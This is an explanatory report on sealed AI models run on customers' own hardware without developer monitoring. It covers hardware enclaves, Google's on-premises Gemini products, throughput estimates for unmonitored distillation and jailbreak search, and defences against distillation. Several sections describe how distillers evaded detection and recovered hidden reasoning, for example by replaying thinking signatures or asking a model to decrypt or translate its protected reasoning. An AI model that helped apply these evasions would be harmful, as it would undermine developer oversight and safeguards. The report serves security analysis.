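# Distillation and jailbreak search on a sealed AI model run locally without monitoring

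## What a sealed model is and how much its holder can ask of it

A sealed AI model runs on a customer's own machines, but hardware encryption stops the customer from reading it. Sealing is a compromise between two older ways of supplying a language model: keeping it on the developer's servers and answering requests over the network, or publishing it for anyone to download. It appeals to armies, banks and hospitals, which are often not allowed to send their data to another company's computers, and to developers who want to sell to them without giving the model away.

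A company that answers requests on its own servers can read, count and refuse them. It may be unable to do any of this once the model is in a customer's building, perhaps with no network connection. Someone there could then use the model's answers to train a cheaper copy, search at leisure for inputs that get around its safety training, or try to reconstruct the model itself. The encryption does not cover the answers, so the risk depends largely on who else is monitoring the model's use and how many questions the machine can answer in a day.

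### Weights, tokens, enclaves and attestation

The encryption protects the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it behaves. Anyone who has the weights can run the model, copy it, and retrain it to stop refusing requests. The largest models have between hundreds of billions and a few trillion weights, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by the security company Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models.

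A language model reads a prompt as a string of tokens, each a word or part of a word, and writes its reply one token at a time. Tokens are therefore the natural measure of how much output anyone has obtained from it. In English, a token averages about four characters.

Weights are hard to hide from a machine's owner because the machine has to use them. Encrypting the file on disk is easy, but the processor ordinarily must multiply the actual numbers to produce an answer. Cryptographic methods can compute on numbers that stay encrypted, but *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) reports that they take up to 10,000 times the ordinary running time and storage, which rules them out for a language model.

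The practical alternative is a trusted execution environment, or enclave, which is a part of a processor that keeps its code and data encrypted and unreadable to the machine's owner. In the design that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe, even the operating system cannot read the enclave's memory, and the usual debugging tools do not work inside it.

Attestation is the hardware's signed proof of what it is running, which lets a developer ship encrypted weights with some confidence. As the machine starts, the hardware takes fingerprints of the startup code, the operating system and the program that will run the model, and signs them with a key rooted in the chip. A separate service holds the decryption key for the weights. It checks the signature, compares the fingerprints with those of the approved software, and releases the key into the enclave only if they match. A customer who rewrote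 the program to copy the weights out would change the fingerprint and get no key. Graphics processors (GPUs) do most of the model's arithmetic, so they need the weights too. Some GPUs have their own enclave and can decrypt the weights themselves; otherwise an enclave on the main processor decrypts them and passes them along.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat the secrecy of the weights and the secrecy of the queries as independent choices. An enclave can hide the weights from the customer, the prompts and answers from everyone but the customer, or both. A developer could therefore seal the weights and still monitor the model by having every prompt sent back to it. Sealing the weights does not hide the answers, which must leave the enclave in readable form to be useful. Someone needs only the answers to train a copy, find jailbreaks (inputs that make a model give help its safeguards should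 refuse), or try to infer the weights from outside. All three remain possible when the seal holds perfectly, so that is the interesting case.

### Hosted, sealed and open

The table sets sealed local access beside the two older arrangements.

| | Hosted access | Sealed local access | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the weights | The developer or its cloud provider | The recipient, in encrypted form it cannot read | Anyone who downloads them |
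| Who sees the queries | The developer | The recipient; the developer too, if the system sends logs back | Only whoever runs the model |
| Who can cap use | The developer | The recipient; the developer only through limits built into the sealed software | Nobody but the user |
| Who can patch the model or its filters | The developer, for everyone at once | The developer writes the patch; the recipient may have to install it | Nobody can patch copies already downloaded |
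| Who can cut off use | The developer, account by account | The developer, if the machine needs its permission to keep running; otherwise only the recipient | Nobody |

Most of the entries in the middle column depend on the kind of sealed server. One that must report to its developer every half hour is much like a hosted service located on the customer's premises. One with no network connection is close to open weights, except that the recipient cannot alter the model or run it on other machines. The same company sells both kinds.

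### How Google supplies Gemini to other people's buildings

Google Distributed Cloud is a version of Google's cloud software that runs in the customer's own data centre. It has a connected version and an air-gapped version, which Sambi (2026), the Google vice-president in charge of the product, describes as fully disconnected and running on hardware from Google. *Bringing Gemini and Google Agentspace to you on-premises* (Shirodkar, 2025) announced in April 2025 that Google's Gemini models were coming to the platform. They became generally available on the air-gapped version that August, while the connected version was still in preview, according to SiliconANGLE's *Gemini AI lands on Google Distributed Cloud for secure on-premises adoption* (2025). *Google adds AI & partner tools to air-gapped cloud* (Lagonsin, 2026) reported that air-gapped customers could run Gemini 3.5 Flash by the end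 of October 2026.

The connected version leaves Google with a good deal of control. In its manual, Google Cloud specifies a single Dell server with eight NVIDIA H200 GPUs, which the customer buys and a Google technician sets up. The model, Gemini 2.5 Flash in the manual's edition, runs inside confidential virtual machines, a form of enclave that encloses a whole virtual computer. The server needs a constant internet connection for remote attestation. If attestation stops for more than 30 consecutive minutes, the virtual machines shut down until it resumes. Google can therefore, in effect, turn the model off, and a customer cannot disconnect the server and keep using the model in private.

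Google also gets some record of how heavily the customer uses the model. Logging is "always enabled", and Google Cloud lists the figures that the server exports to its cloud: tokens in and out, successful requests, the number of distinct users, and how busy each GPU is. Customers can see these figures in their own Google Cloud accounts. Where it lists them, Google Cloud does not state whether the logs include the text of prompts or which of its staff can see the logged data. According to Google Cloud's *Overview of Gemini on GDC connected API*, the customer can retain all of its data on its own premises, which suggests that prompt text stays there and only the usage figures are sent to Google.

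Google Cloud mentions neither a cap on queries nor a separate filter for prompts and answers when it describes how the connected product works. This is weak evidence that neither exists, since a vendor could easily leave them out of a hardware overview. Either way, Gemini's training to refuse harmful requests comes with the model because it is part of the weights.

In *Delivering a secure, open, and sovereign digital world*, Gupta and Haridas, both senior managers at Google Cloud, write that the air-gapped version can stay permanently disconnected. They say that without a physical connection, Google can neither remotely access a customer's workloads nor shut them down. They name NATO's communications agency, the German armed forces and the US Air Force among the organisations that have chosen the platform, but do not say which of these run Gemini on it.

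Google's control at such a site is mainly contractual. Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped Service Specific Terms* prohibit customers from using outputs to create or improve models similar to Google's, and from reverse engineering the models or extracting their components. Google may suspend a customer immediately if it suspects either. But Google cannot reach the site, so it is hard to see how it would come to suspect a violation, or what it could do to suspend a customer there beyond telling them to stop and ending updates.

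The same terms require the customer to log access by the small group of staff who can copy, download or modify the software and the model files, but not to log what ordinary users ask the model. Google covers whether and how the software itself collects data in separate documentation. Customers who run the site themselves must install each new release within 30 days of notice, so a fix for a newly found jailbreak could take a month to arrive even if they comply.

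Some air-gapped sites may still be monitored. Gupta and Haridas write that customers may choose a third party instead of Google to operate the infrastructure, which implies that Google staff operate some of the sites. Shirodkar mentions that customers can use Apigee, Google's software for managing access to programming interfaces, to govern language-model requests on the premises. An organisation could therefore cap and log its own staff's requests, but it could also lift the cap.

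In April 2026 the cloud company Cirrascale began offering a smaller air-gapped option, Gemini through Google Distributed Cloud, as LaPan (2026) announced in *Private AI Just Got a Lot More Powerful*. The smallest installation is one eight-GPU server, according to the press report *Google’s Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server*. If a customer can never connect the machine to an outside network, Cirrascale updates the model by unplugging and purging the old server and sending a new one with a newer model on it, so a patch arrives only when the hardware is replaced. According to the press release in TechIntelPro, *Cirrascale Brings Gemini On-Premises via Google Distributed Cloud* (2026), the machines are in Cirrascale's own data centres, so the customer who queries the model and the company that has custody of the server may be different parties. Neither announcement mentions quotas,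 logs or filters.

Google Cloud Dedicated, the newest arrangement, is a separate cloud that a local partner runs under local law. In France the partner is S3NS, whose customers include the defence firm Thales and the electricity company EDF. Google announced in November 2026 that it would bring Gemini to this cloud (Fraga, 2026, *Google prepara Gemini para ambientes de nuvem isolados e altamente seguros*). It has not yet given a launch date, according to the Taiwanese report *Google 將 Gemini 引進主權雲 斷網仍可獨立運作一年* (葉, 2026). The partner can keep the system running for up to 12 months without a connection to Google, and in exceptional cases it can block Google's updates, which would presumably block safety fixes too.

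The partner monitors a Dedicated site. Google Cloud describes a checkpoint at the boundary where the partner reviews and approves data entering and leaving, and a platform where the partner combines logs from the whole system and looks for anomalies. Google's standard operators have no direct access. 葉 does not report whether those logs will include Gemini prompts or whether Google will seal the weights against the partner. The encryption 葉 does describe instead protects customers' data from Google, by letting customers keep their root keys outside Google's infrastructure.

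### A dishonest recipient, an insider, an intruder

How much the missing oversight matters depends on who is abusing the model. The same log can be good evidence against one person and worthless against another, depending mainly on who controls it.

The hardest case is when the organisation holding the machine has itself decided to copy the model or break its safeguards. It can switch off its own logs, edit them, or show the developer clean ones. The developer can trust only records that reach it directly or that the sealed software makes in a form the recipient cannot alter. On Google's connected product, the exported token counts might help, since a server that ran at full capacity day and night for a month would look odd next to ordinary office use. But the counts would not reveal what the questions were, and a customer with a large, legitimate batch of documents might look the same. At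 an air-gapped site that the customer operates, the developer does not receive even the counts.

An insider at an honest recipient is an employee who uses the model for purposes the employer would forbid. The recipient has every reason to read its own logs, but they are useful here only if they tie each query to a person, and they may not. Google Cloud's *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API release notes* (2025) list as a known issue that the product did not support user identity, so credentials had to come from service accounts, which represent a program or a team. The notes date from the first preview, and Google may have changed this since. Someone working through a shared service account would be hard to tell from colleagues unless the employer had put its own login system in front of the model. An insider also competes with the rest of the staff for one server, and would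 probably have to work mostly at night.

An intruder who has broken into the recipient's network from outside needs working credentials to use the model. *Create and manage endpoints*, Google Cloud's instructions for querying the connected version, describes two kinds. An API key (a password that a program sends with each request) can last up to 366 days and works from outside the local network, so an intruder who copied one could in principle use the model for most of a year without entering the network again. A bearer token lasts 12 hours and works only from the local network. A careful recipient can prevent most of this misuse by choosing bearer tokens.

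The developer and an honest recipient both want to stop insiders and intruders from misusing the model. Google's air-gapped terms require the customer to report promptly any unauthorised use it becomes aware of, and an honest customer has reason to comply. The clause does nothing about a customer who is the culprit. If the developer trusts the organisation but worries about its staff, logs that never leave the site may be enough. If it does not trust the organisation, it has to worry about fully unmonitored access, because in an air-gapped deployment it neither sees the queries nor caps their number.

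### How many questions the hardware allows

Access of this kind is sometimes loosely described as unlimited. It has a limit, which is the speed of the machine:

tokens per day = tokens per second × 86,400 × utilisation

There are 86,400 seconds in a day, and utilisation is the fraction of the GPU server's full output that the person uses, from 0 to 1. Tokens per second is the total across all the requests the server handles at once, and any single conversation runs far more slowly than that.

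At 10,000 output tokens a second, a server running at full utilisation would produce 864 million tokens a day. That speed is a round assumption; Google Cloud's description of the eight-GPU machine does not give a speed.

Anthropic has reported extraction from its hosted models on the scale of 16 million exchanges. At 2,000 tokens per exchange, that is 32 billion tokens, which the assumed server would need about 37 days to produce. A smaller, more concentrated set of 800,000 reasoning traces (the working that a model writes out before its final answer) at 5,000 tokens each is 4 billion tokens, which would take a little under 5 days. Someone searching for jailbreaks may need only a few hundred tokens of reply to tell whether an attempt has worked, and at 500 tokens per reply the server would allow about 1.7 million attempts a day.

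Since the speed is a guess, it is worth seeing how much depends on it. All three speeds below are assumptions, at full utilisation.

| Output tokens per second | Tokens per day | 16 million exchanges of 2,000 tokens | 800,000 traces of 5,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 86 million | 370 days | 46 days |
| 10,000 | 864 million | 37 days | 4.6 days |
| 50,000 | 4.3 billion | 7.4 days | 22 hours |

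The time needed scales in the same way with utilisation. An insider who had the server to themselves for half of each day would need 74 days for the large harvest and about 9 for the small one. The formula also leaves out the processing of prompts, which is minor for short questions but can be large when each prompt includes a long document.

The size of the model probably matters more than anything else in the calculation. To produce each token, the server has to work through all the active weights (some designs use only a portion of the weights at a time), so a model with ten times as many active weights runs at roughly a tenth of the speed. The 37 days would become a year. Size also determines whether the model fits in the server's memory. Chrapek and colleagues estimate that one 94-gigabyte H100, the GPU they tested, holds a model of about 30 billion weights. Eight H200s have a little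 over 1,100 gigabytes between them, enough for about 500 billion weights at the usual two bytes each, before allowing for working memory. A model of a few trillion weights would need heavy compression or several servers. The models that Google names for its connected and air-gapped versions are both from Flash, the lighter and faster line of the Gemini family, which is at least consistent with this limit.

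Enclaves also slow the model slightly. Chrapek and colleagues ran Llama 2 7B, a small open model, on an H100 and measured 4 to 8 percent lower throughput with confidential mode on than with it off. The slowdown shrank as they processed more and longer requests together, as anyone harvesting answers in bulk would do. At these rates, the 37 days would become 39 or 40, which is too small a difference to deter anyone.

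That result is for a model that fits on one GPU, and it may be a poor guide to anything larger. When several H100s share a model, the fast direct links between them are unencrypted, so in confidential mode the traffic has to go through the host processor. Chrapek and colleagues did not measure a language model spread over several confidential GPUs, but they expected it to run much slower. For GPUs in separate rented machines, they cite a ceiling of 3 gigabytes a second on data transfer, against 40 without confidential mode. The H200s in Google's connected server belong to the same generation as the H100. NVIDIA's next generation, Blackwell, encrypts the direct links, and Lagonsin reports that servers with a later version of those chips became generally available on the air-gapped platform in October 2026. A sealed model on older hardware could therefore run much slower than the same model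 unsealed, while on newer hardware the gap may be small. Chrapek and colleagues had no access to the newer chips in confidential mode and could only predict that the extra encryption would slow them somewhat.

A single sealed server is not an especially fast source of answers compared with a hosted service, which runs on many such servers. A person with enough accounts could use several of those at once, but somebody might notice. The holder of a sealed server has a fixed capacity but can use it every day for as long as the machine stays in service. The holder can also buy more machines. Shirodkar describes Google's platform as scaling from one server to hundreds of racks, and ten of the assumed servers would cut the 37 days to less than four.

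Getting the answers off the premises is also fairly easy. A dishonest recipient already has them, while an insider or intruder at an air-gapped site would have to carry them out physically. At four characters a token, 32 billion tokens is about 128 gigabytes of plain text, and the 800,000 traces come to about 16 gigabytes. Either set would fit on a memory stick.

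## How hosted services detect and stop extraction

A developer that hosts its own model can try to stop people from using its answers to copy it. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, notes that US companies have spent heavily on protecting their weights from theft, and that distillation (training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher) bypasses those defences. To interfere with distillation, a developer has to know who is sending requests, how many they send, and how the requests resemble each other. Anthropic and OpenAI published a good deal in 2026 about how they use this information, mostly in accounts of campaigns they had caught.

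### The campaigns that companies reported in 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of having more than 16 million exchanges (a prompt and its reply) with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the three used proxy services, which open accounts in bulk and resell the access.

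*Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic's threat report for September, gives larger numbers. It describes new campaigns by DeepSeek and Moonshot and others by firms Anthropic had not named before, including Alibaba. The table gives Anthropic's counts, except for the last column, which is an estimate using the earlier assumptions for a sealed server (2,000 tokens per exchange and 10,000 output tokens a second at full utilisation).

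| Company | Period | Exchanges | Time for one sealed server to write as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Reported February 2026 | Over 150,000 | 8 hours |
| Moonshot | Reported February 2026 | Over 3.4 million | 8 days |
| MiniMax | Reported February 2026 | Over 13 million | 30 days |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April 2026 | Over 400,000 | 22 hours |
| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | Over 151 million | 350 days |
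| Moonshot | May to July 2026 | Over 23 million | 53 days |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July 2026 | Over 3.4 million | 8 days |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | Over 12.1 million | 28 days |

One server could match any of these except Alibaba's within two months. Matching Alibaba's peak of nearly 3 million exchanges a day, which came from more than 3,500 accounts, would take about seven of the assumed servers.

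The counts probably overstate how much went into training. Moonshot and DeepSeek were passing some of their own customers' requests to Claude and returning its answers as if their own models had written them. Anthropic states only that Moonshot kept at least a portion of those answers. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected. But 2,000 tokens may be too low for the coding and multi-step tasks that several of these companies wanted.

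Google reported a smaller campaign of over 100,000 requests against Gemini, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*. OpenAI's best-documented case was also small in volume, but more ingenious. On 30 September, OpenAI reported in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* that someone had been extracting its models' hidden reasoning since the first week of July. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, reports 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July, and 15,000 suspicious users by 28 July, when OpenAI shut the operation down. OpenAI linked a core cluster of the activity to people working for Moonshot.

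The broadest accusation had come earlier in September, when the NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The three US agencies wrote that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu's name outside China) had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and that distillation was the core of the companies' development strategy.

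### Disputes over the evidence

Distillation is common and legal in itself. Anthropic acknowledges that leading AI companies routinely distil their own models into smaller and cheaper ones. On 9 September, China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the US allegations as having no basis in fact or law and called distillation a neutral, widely used technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*.

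The companies' complaint is therefore mainly about how the Chinese firms got access. In *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, a commentary on the site of the legal research group LawAI, Sokhansanj (2026) argues that a trade-secret claim over distillation is very unlikely to succeed under current US law. Sokhansanj adds that if every breach of a website's terms counted as theft, the idea of theft would have no limit. False identities and misrepresented credentials are more serious because they could support a civil or criminal claim under US computer-crime law. The recipient of a sealed model normally needs no false identity because it obtained the machine under its own name, so the developer would probably have to rely on the contract.

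Nearly all the figures come from the companies that say they are the victims, and outsiders cannot check them against the logs. Johnson points out that OpenAI published no technical evidence for naming Moonshot and declined to share more, citing security. Anthropic describes its methods in more detail and reports that industry partners saw the same actors in some cases. Anthropic also has a policy interest, since it cites the campaigns as a reason for US export controls on chips.

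The joint advisory contains at least one mistake. The agencies list models that DeepSeek distilled "between late 2024 and mid-2025", but the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. The end date may be wrong, because DeepSeek kept releasing new versions of V3, one of the two student models the agencies name, after mid-2025. Their list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI published for anyone to download, so distilling it required no illicit access. The claim that large campaigns took place seems well supported, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all describe them. The exact counts and some attributions deserve less confidence.

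### Recognising a campaign across many accounts

A single prompt from a distiller can look harmless. Anthropic's example asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and back its insights with complete reasoning. Anthropic treats such a prompt as a sign of extraction when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability. DeepSeek's accounts also sent requests in sync and shared payment methods, which suggested to Anthropic that one operator was spreading a single workload across them.

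Counting requests account by account would miss much of this. The exchanges that Anthropic reported in February averaged fewer than 700 per account. The 4,000 users OpenAI noticed in July had sent an average of four suspicious prompts each over two days. Only someone who can compare all the accounts can detect such a campaign.

Companies can detect some signs of extraction without reading the prompts. The agencies advise them to watch for new accounts that go straight to maximum usage, subscriptions that consume far more than their price suggests, and traffic on the scale of a large enterprise. A developer could run rough versions of these tests on the usage totals that Google's connected server exports, but would still struggle to tell extraction from heavy legitimate use.

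Distillers respond by making their traffic look like ordinary use. Anthropic found one proxy network that was running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixing distillation with requests from unrelated customers. For distillation, Xiaomi replayed conversations that real users had held with its own models, so the prompts were genuine. SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, bought transcripts from intermediaries that had logged their users' conversations with Claude. Anthropic had no unusual requests to find in that case, because the users had written them for ordinary reasons and a hosted developer cannot see where its answers go afterwards.

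Legitimate work can also look like extraction. The Center for Data Innovation, a US policy institute, warns that badly drafted laws against distillation could make it a crime for academics to benchmark models. Detection systems presumably have the same problem, because a researcher running a benchmark also sends thousands of similar prompts.

### Tracing accounts to an organisation

Once a developer suspects that accounts belong together, it tries to identify who is behind them. Anthropic used IP addresses, request metadata, and signs of shared infrastructure. It traced some of DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched details of Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior staff. For MiniMax, it compared the timing of the traffic with the company's published product plans. Anthropic detected that campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic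 released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

Attribution allows a developer to act against an organisation as a whole. By September, Anthropic had stopped treating proxy accounts one at a time and was trying to connect them to a company first, then enforce against everything connected to it. Attribution is weakest when requests pass through an intermediary. The agencies note that some services that resell access to many models automatically remove information about who sent a request, leaving the developer with only the reseller's identity.

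### Bans, limits and charges

OpenAI bans whole networks of accounts at a time, from several thousand to tens of thousands of accounts a week, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 (*大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战*, 2026). Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts for distillation, some of them less than two hours after an attack began, according to 许 (*Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, 2026).

Bans have limited effect when the distiller has replacements ready. Just Security, a law and policy journal, reports that within hours, new accounts replaced the ones Anthropic had banned. When Anthropic closed a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly shifted its traffic to a second pool. The agencies describe software that automatically switches to another route when a provider blocks one.

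Banning accounts may still help because it can limit how many outputs a distiller collects. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), an issue brief by an industry body for leading AI developers, notes that a student model's abilities depend partly on the number of outputs its makers obtain and the computing power they have for training. Bans that delay a distiller by days or cost it money may therefore leave it with a weaker student. They also slow a search for jailbreaks, for much the same reason.

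To make extraction attempts harder and more expensive, Anthropic can require users to prove their identity when it detects signs of resale or access from an unsupported country, and it bans those who do not. Accounts that keep trying to extract reasoning get stricter usage limits. On 24 September 2026, Anthropic also began charging for requests that its safeguards block, provided that the safeguard in question wrongly blocks fewer than 0.1 percent of requests. The agencies also recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers, which depends on detecting suspicious use first.

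Safeguards can lead a distiller to switch to another model. Anthropic reports that Zhipu tried to extract hacking skills from Claude Fable, its strongest generally available model, and gave up because the safeguards spoiled the results. Zhipu's staff then switched to the older Opus 4.6 and to another US company's leading model, which they judged less well protected.

Detection also costs the developer money, since distillers are paying customers. 许 reports that Anthropic gave up meaningful revenue on trillions of tokens by turning them away. A company under commercial pressure could easily justify looking less hard.

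### Withholding the reasoning

Distillers particularly want the reasoning trace because it teaches a student model more than the final answer does. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore show customers a summary and withhold the full trace. This is difficult because a conversation can span many requests, and the model needs its earlier reasoning to continue.

Anthropic's solution was to return a "thinking signature", a reference that the customer's software sends back with the next request so that Anthropic's system can look up the reasoning trace. Moonshot and DeepSeek got around this by saving the signature, opening a new session and getting Claude to turn the signature back into the full text. The people behind the July campaign against OpenAI did something similar. They copied encrypted reasoning out of one conversation and asked the model in another to decrypt it and write it out. OpenAI stresses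 that these attackers did not break its encryption.

OpenAI has closed that route. Its system now also discards the stored reasoning if a user edits an earlier message in the conversation, according to *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O’Shei, 2026). Anthropic has introduced a similar rule, called preserved thinking, which prevents programming accounts opened after 31 August 2026 from changing the text that comes before Claude's reasoning. Older Claude models cannot read the reasoning of newer ones, and only the organisation that made the original request can use the reasoning of Claude Sonnet 5.5.

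These rules protect stored reasoning, but a distiller can also ask a model to write out its reasoning again. Alibaba added a fixed prompt to every request that made Claude put its reasoning in the visible reply, between text tags. Others told it to translate its earlier reasoning into another language. Anthropic uses a two-stage classifier, a separate program that judges each request, to catch attempts like these. According to 许, it wrongly flags fewer than 0.1 percent of innocent requests, but that figure does not measure how many extraction attempts get past it. OpenAI runs a comparable check on the text its models send to outside tools, because attackers had found they could make a model leak its reasoning there.

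Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) estimates, from what it calls early evidence, that the company's new methods have cut the data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99 percent. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes Anthropic's more precise wording, that the number of reasoning tokens extracted is "10 to 100 times lower" than before, so the figure does not cover ordinary answers. Anthropic can also count only the extraction it knows about. A 99 percent cut to a campaign of Alibaba's size would still leave the reasoning from about 1.5 million exchanges, which is a substantial training set.

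OpenAI measured its progress with a test in which six AI models acted as attackers, according to 新智元. Attempts to recover protected reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0 percent of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2 percent of the time against its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Human operators with months to work may do better than those models. In one case Anthropic observed, a company sent Claude more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique for extracting reasoning. Anthropic's systems rejected the great majority, but the company used the techniques that had worked in a larger campaign.

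On the assumed sealed server, the same experiment would take about 40 minutes at 2,000 tokens a request, and at a disconnected site the developer would never learn of it. On a hosted service, the developer can train its classifier on the new attacks if it notices the experiment in time.

Withholding reasoning also disadvantages honest users. O'Shei objects that customers pay for reasoning tokens and need to see them to tell when an automated process is going wrong. Preserved thinking has also forced some developers to rewrite their software. O'Shei's objection would be stronger at an air-gapped site, where the customer may have nobody else to ask why the model did something.

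### Sharing what each company sees

When a distiller spreads its work across several providers, each provider sees only part of it. Zhipu, for example, collected answers from one US company's model and had Claude grade them. Anthropic therefore shares technical indicators (traces that could let another company recognise the same operation) with other AI developers, cloud providers and the authorities. OpenAI shared details of the July campaign with groups including the Frontier Model Forum, and said that other companies' models had the same flaw.

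Sharing information can work because distillers use the same suppliers. Some of the accounts in Alibaba's pools also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so a company that identifies a proxy network while pursuing one customer may also expose the network's other customers. In April the White House complained of "tens of thousands of proxy accounts", according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. The three agencies want the sharing to include cloud platforms and resellers, which handle traffic to several models at once. Sharing depends on everyone taking part, and Anthropic warns that distillers will go to whichever model has the weakest protection.

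### Which defences need the queries

| Defence | Information it needs | Does it survive when the developer sees no queries? |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising patterns across accounts | The text, timing and volume of requests from many accounts | No. If the server exports usage totals, the developer still learns the volume |
| Attribution through metadata and payment | Network addresses, technical details of requests, payment records | Partly. The contract names the recipient, but the developer cannot link a query to a person |
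| Identity checks | Proof of who the customer is | Yes, before delivery, and usually for the organisation only |
| Bans | Which accounts are extracting, and the power to refuse them | No, unless the machine needs the developer's permission to keep running |
| Tighter limits and charges for blocked requests | A running count of each customer's requests and refusals | Only if the sealed software does the counting |
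| Restricted access to reasoning | Nothing about the user for the basic rule; reports of new tricks to keep it working | Partly. The software can withhold the trace, but the developer does not learn when someone gets around it |
| Classifier for extraction attempts | The text of each request, and examples of new attacks | Partly. It can run inside the enclave, but it falls behind between updates |
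| Pooled intelligence | Sightings from several companies | Partly. A warning about a buyer helps before the sale; the site itself supplies no new sightings |

The defences that still work best on a sealed machine are those a developer can apply before shipping it, and they may be more useful than they look. Anthropic has seen no distillation attempts on Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which the general public cannot use, but it saw many on the models that anyone with a payment card could use. Buying a sealed server is also conspicuous. Someone can open a hosted account with a stolen card in a few minutes, but would find it harder to get Google to send a technician to a false address.

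A determined company could presumably still order a server through a front. According to Anthropic, MiniMax set up a proxy service through a shell company with no obvious link to its parent, to collect other people's conversations with Claude and OpenAI's models. A company that got a server through a front would not need the thousands of accounts, stolen cards and replacement pools that hosted distillers now have to maintain.

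## How a model is distilled from its outputs

After a month, a company that had obtained a sealed server through a front would have a large amount of text, but it would still have to train a student model on other machines. The student's quality would depend on what the teacher's interface returns, which model the company starts from, and how much computing power it can use for training.

### From prompts to a tested student

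*Open-SWE-Traces* (Ahmad, Ludwig and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2026) documents the whole process for a student model that repairs software. Its two teachers, MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen3.5-122B, are open models, but someone with a sealed teacher would go through much the same steps.

The distiller first chooses prompts. Ahmad and colleagues took 20,000 real code changes from public software projects in nine programming languages and asked the teachers to fix the problems those changes addressed. The most useful prompts are those the teacher can handle but the student cannot. It also helps if a computer can check the answers, as it can when programs come with tests or mathematics problems have known answers. This is probably why so much distillation research concerns coding and mathematics.

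The distiller then collects the teacher's output. In this case the teachers worked as agents that read files, ran commands and revised their changes over dozens of turns. They wrote about 6.8 billion tokens in total, apparently counted before the last round of filtering. The sealed server assumed earlier would need about eight days to write that much, and longer in practice because it also has to read the growing record of each task.

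Some of the output is worthless or harmful as training material. Ahmad and colleagues threw out attempts that ran out of turns, changed nothing, altered the tests instead of fixing the bug, or looked up the solution in the project's history. That left 207,489 records of complete attempts, of which 65,244 (31 percent) had fixed the problem, although the paper gives the pass rate as about 40.6 percent. *Compress-Distill* (Griot, Scotti and Abraham, 2026) was stricter and kept only reasoning traces that ended in the right answer, about 283,000 from each of two teachers. When a teacher answered a question wrongly, it was asked again, up to a set number of tries.

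Training usually means fine-tuning, which adjusts the weights of an existing model instead of building one from scratch. Ahmad and colleagues fine-tuned three versions of Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model with 30 billion weights that uses about 3 billion of them for each token. After training, the distiller tests the student on problems from outside the training set. It should also test the student before training, because a good final score may mean only that the student was already good.

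### Answers, probabilities, scores and grades

A distiller can learn from a teacher in four ways, which need different things from it.

The simplest is to train on answers alone. The student takes in the prompt and the teacher's reply, and training raises the probability it gives to each token that the teacher wrote:

loss = −Σ log q(token)

Here q is the student's probability for a token, given everything before it, and the sum runs over the tokens in the reply. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce the loss. The reply can include the reasoning trace if it is visible. This method needs only text, so it works through any interface that returns text.

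A richer method is to match the teacher's token probabilities. Before a model picks its next token, it gives every possible token a score, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where zᵢ is the logit of token i. T is the temperature, and raising it flattens the probabilities, so that unlikely tokens count for more. The student computes its own probabilities q in the same way, and training reduces the gap between the two, which the Kullback-Leibler divergence measures:

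loss = T² × Σᵢ pᵢ × log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

The factor T² is there because a higher temperature would otherwise weaken the training signal.

Suppose the prompt is "The capital of Australia is" and only three tokens are possible. The teacher assigns most of the probability to Canberra, while the student assigns about the same probability to Canberra and Sydney.

| Token | Teacher's logit | Teacher, T = 1 | Teacher, T = 2 | Student's logit | Student, T = 1 | Student, T = 2 |
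|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 4 | 86.7% | 66.5% | 2 | 46.8% | 42.2% |
| Sydney | 2 | 11.7% | 24.5% | 2 | 46.8% | 42.2% |
| Melbourne | 0 | 1.6% | 9.0% | 0 | 6.3% | 15.5% |

The loss is 0.35 at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 2 the divergence is 0.12, and multiplying by T² gives a loss of 0.48. Training moves all three of the student's probabilities towards the teacher's at once. Training on answers alone would usually give the student only "Canberra". The distiller would have to ask the question about 63 times, on average, to get "Melbourne" once.

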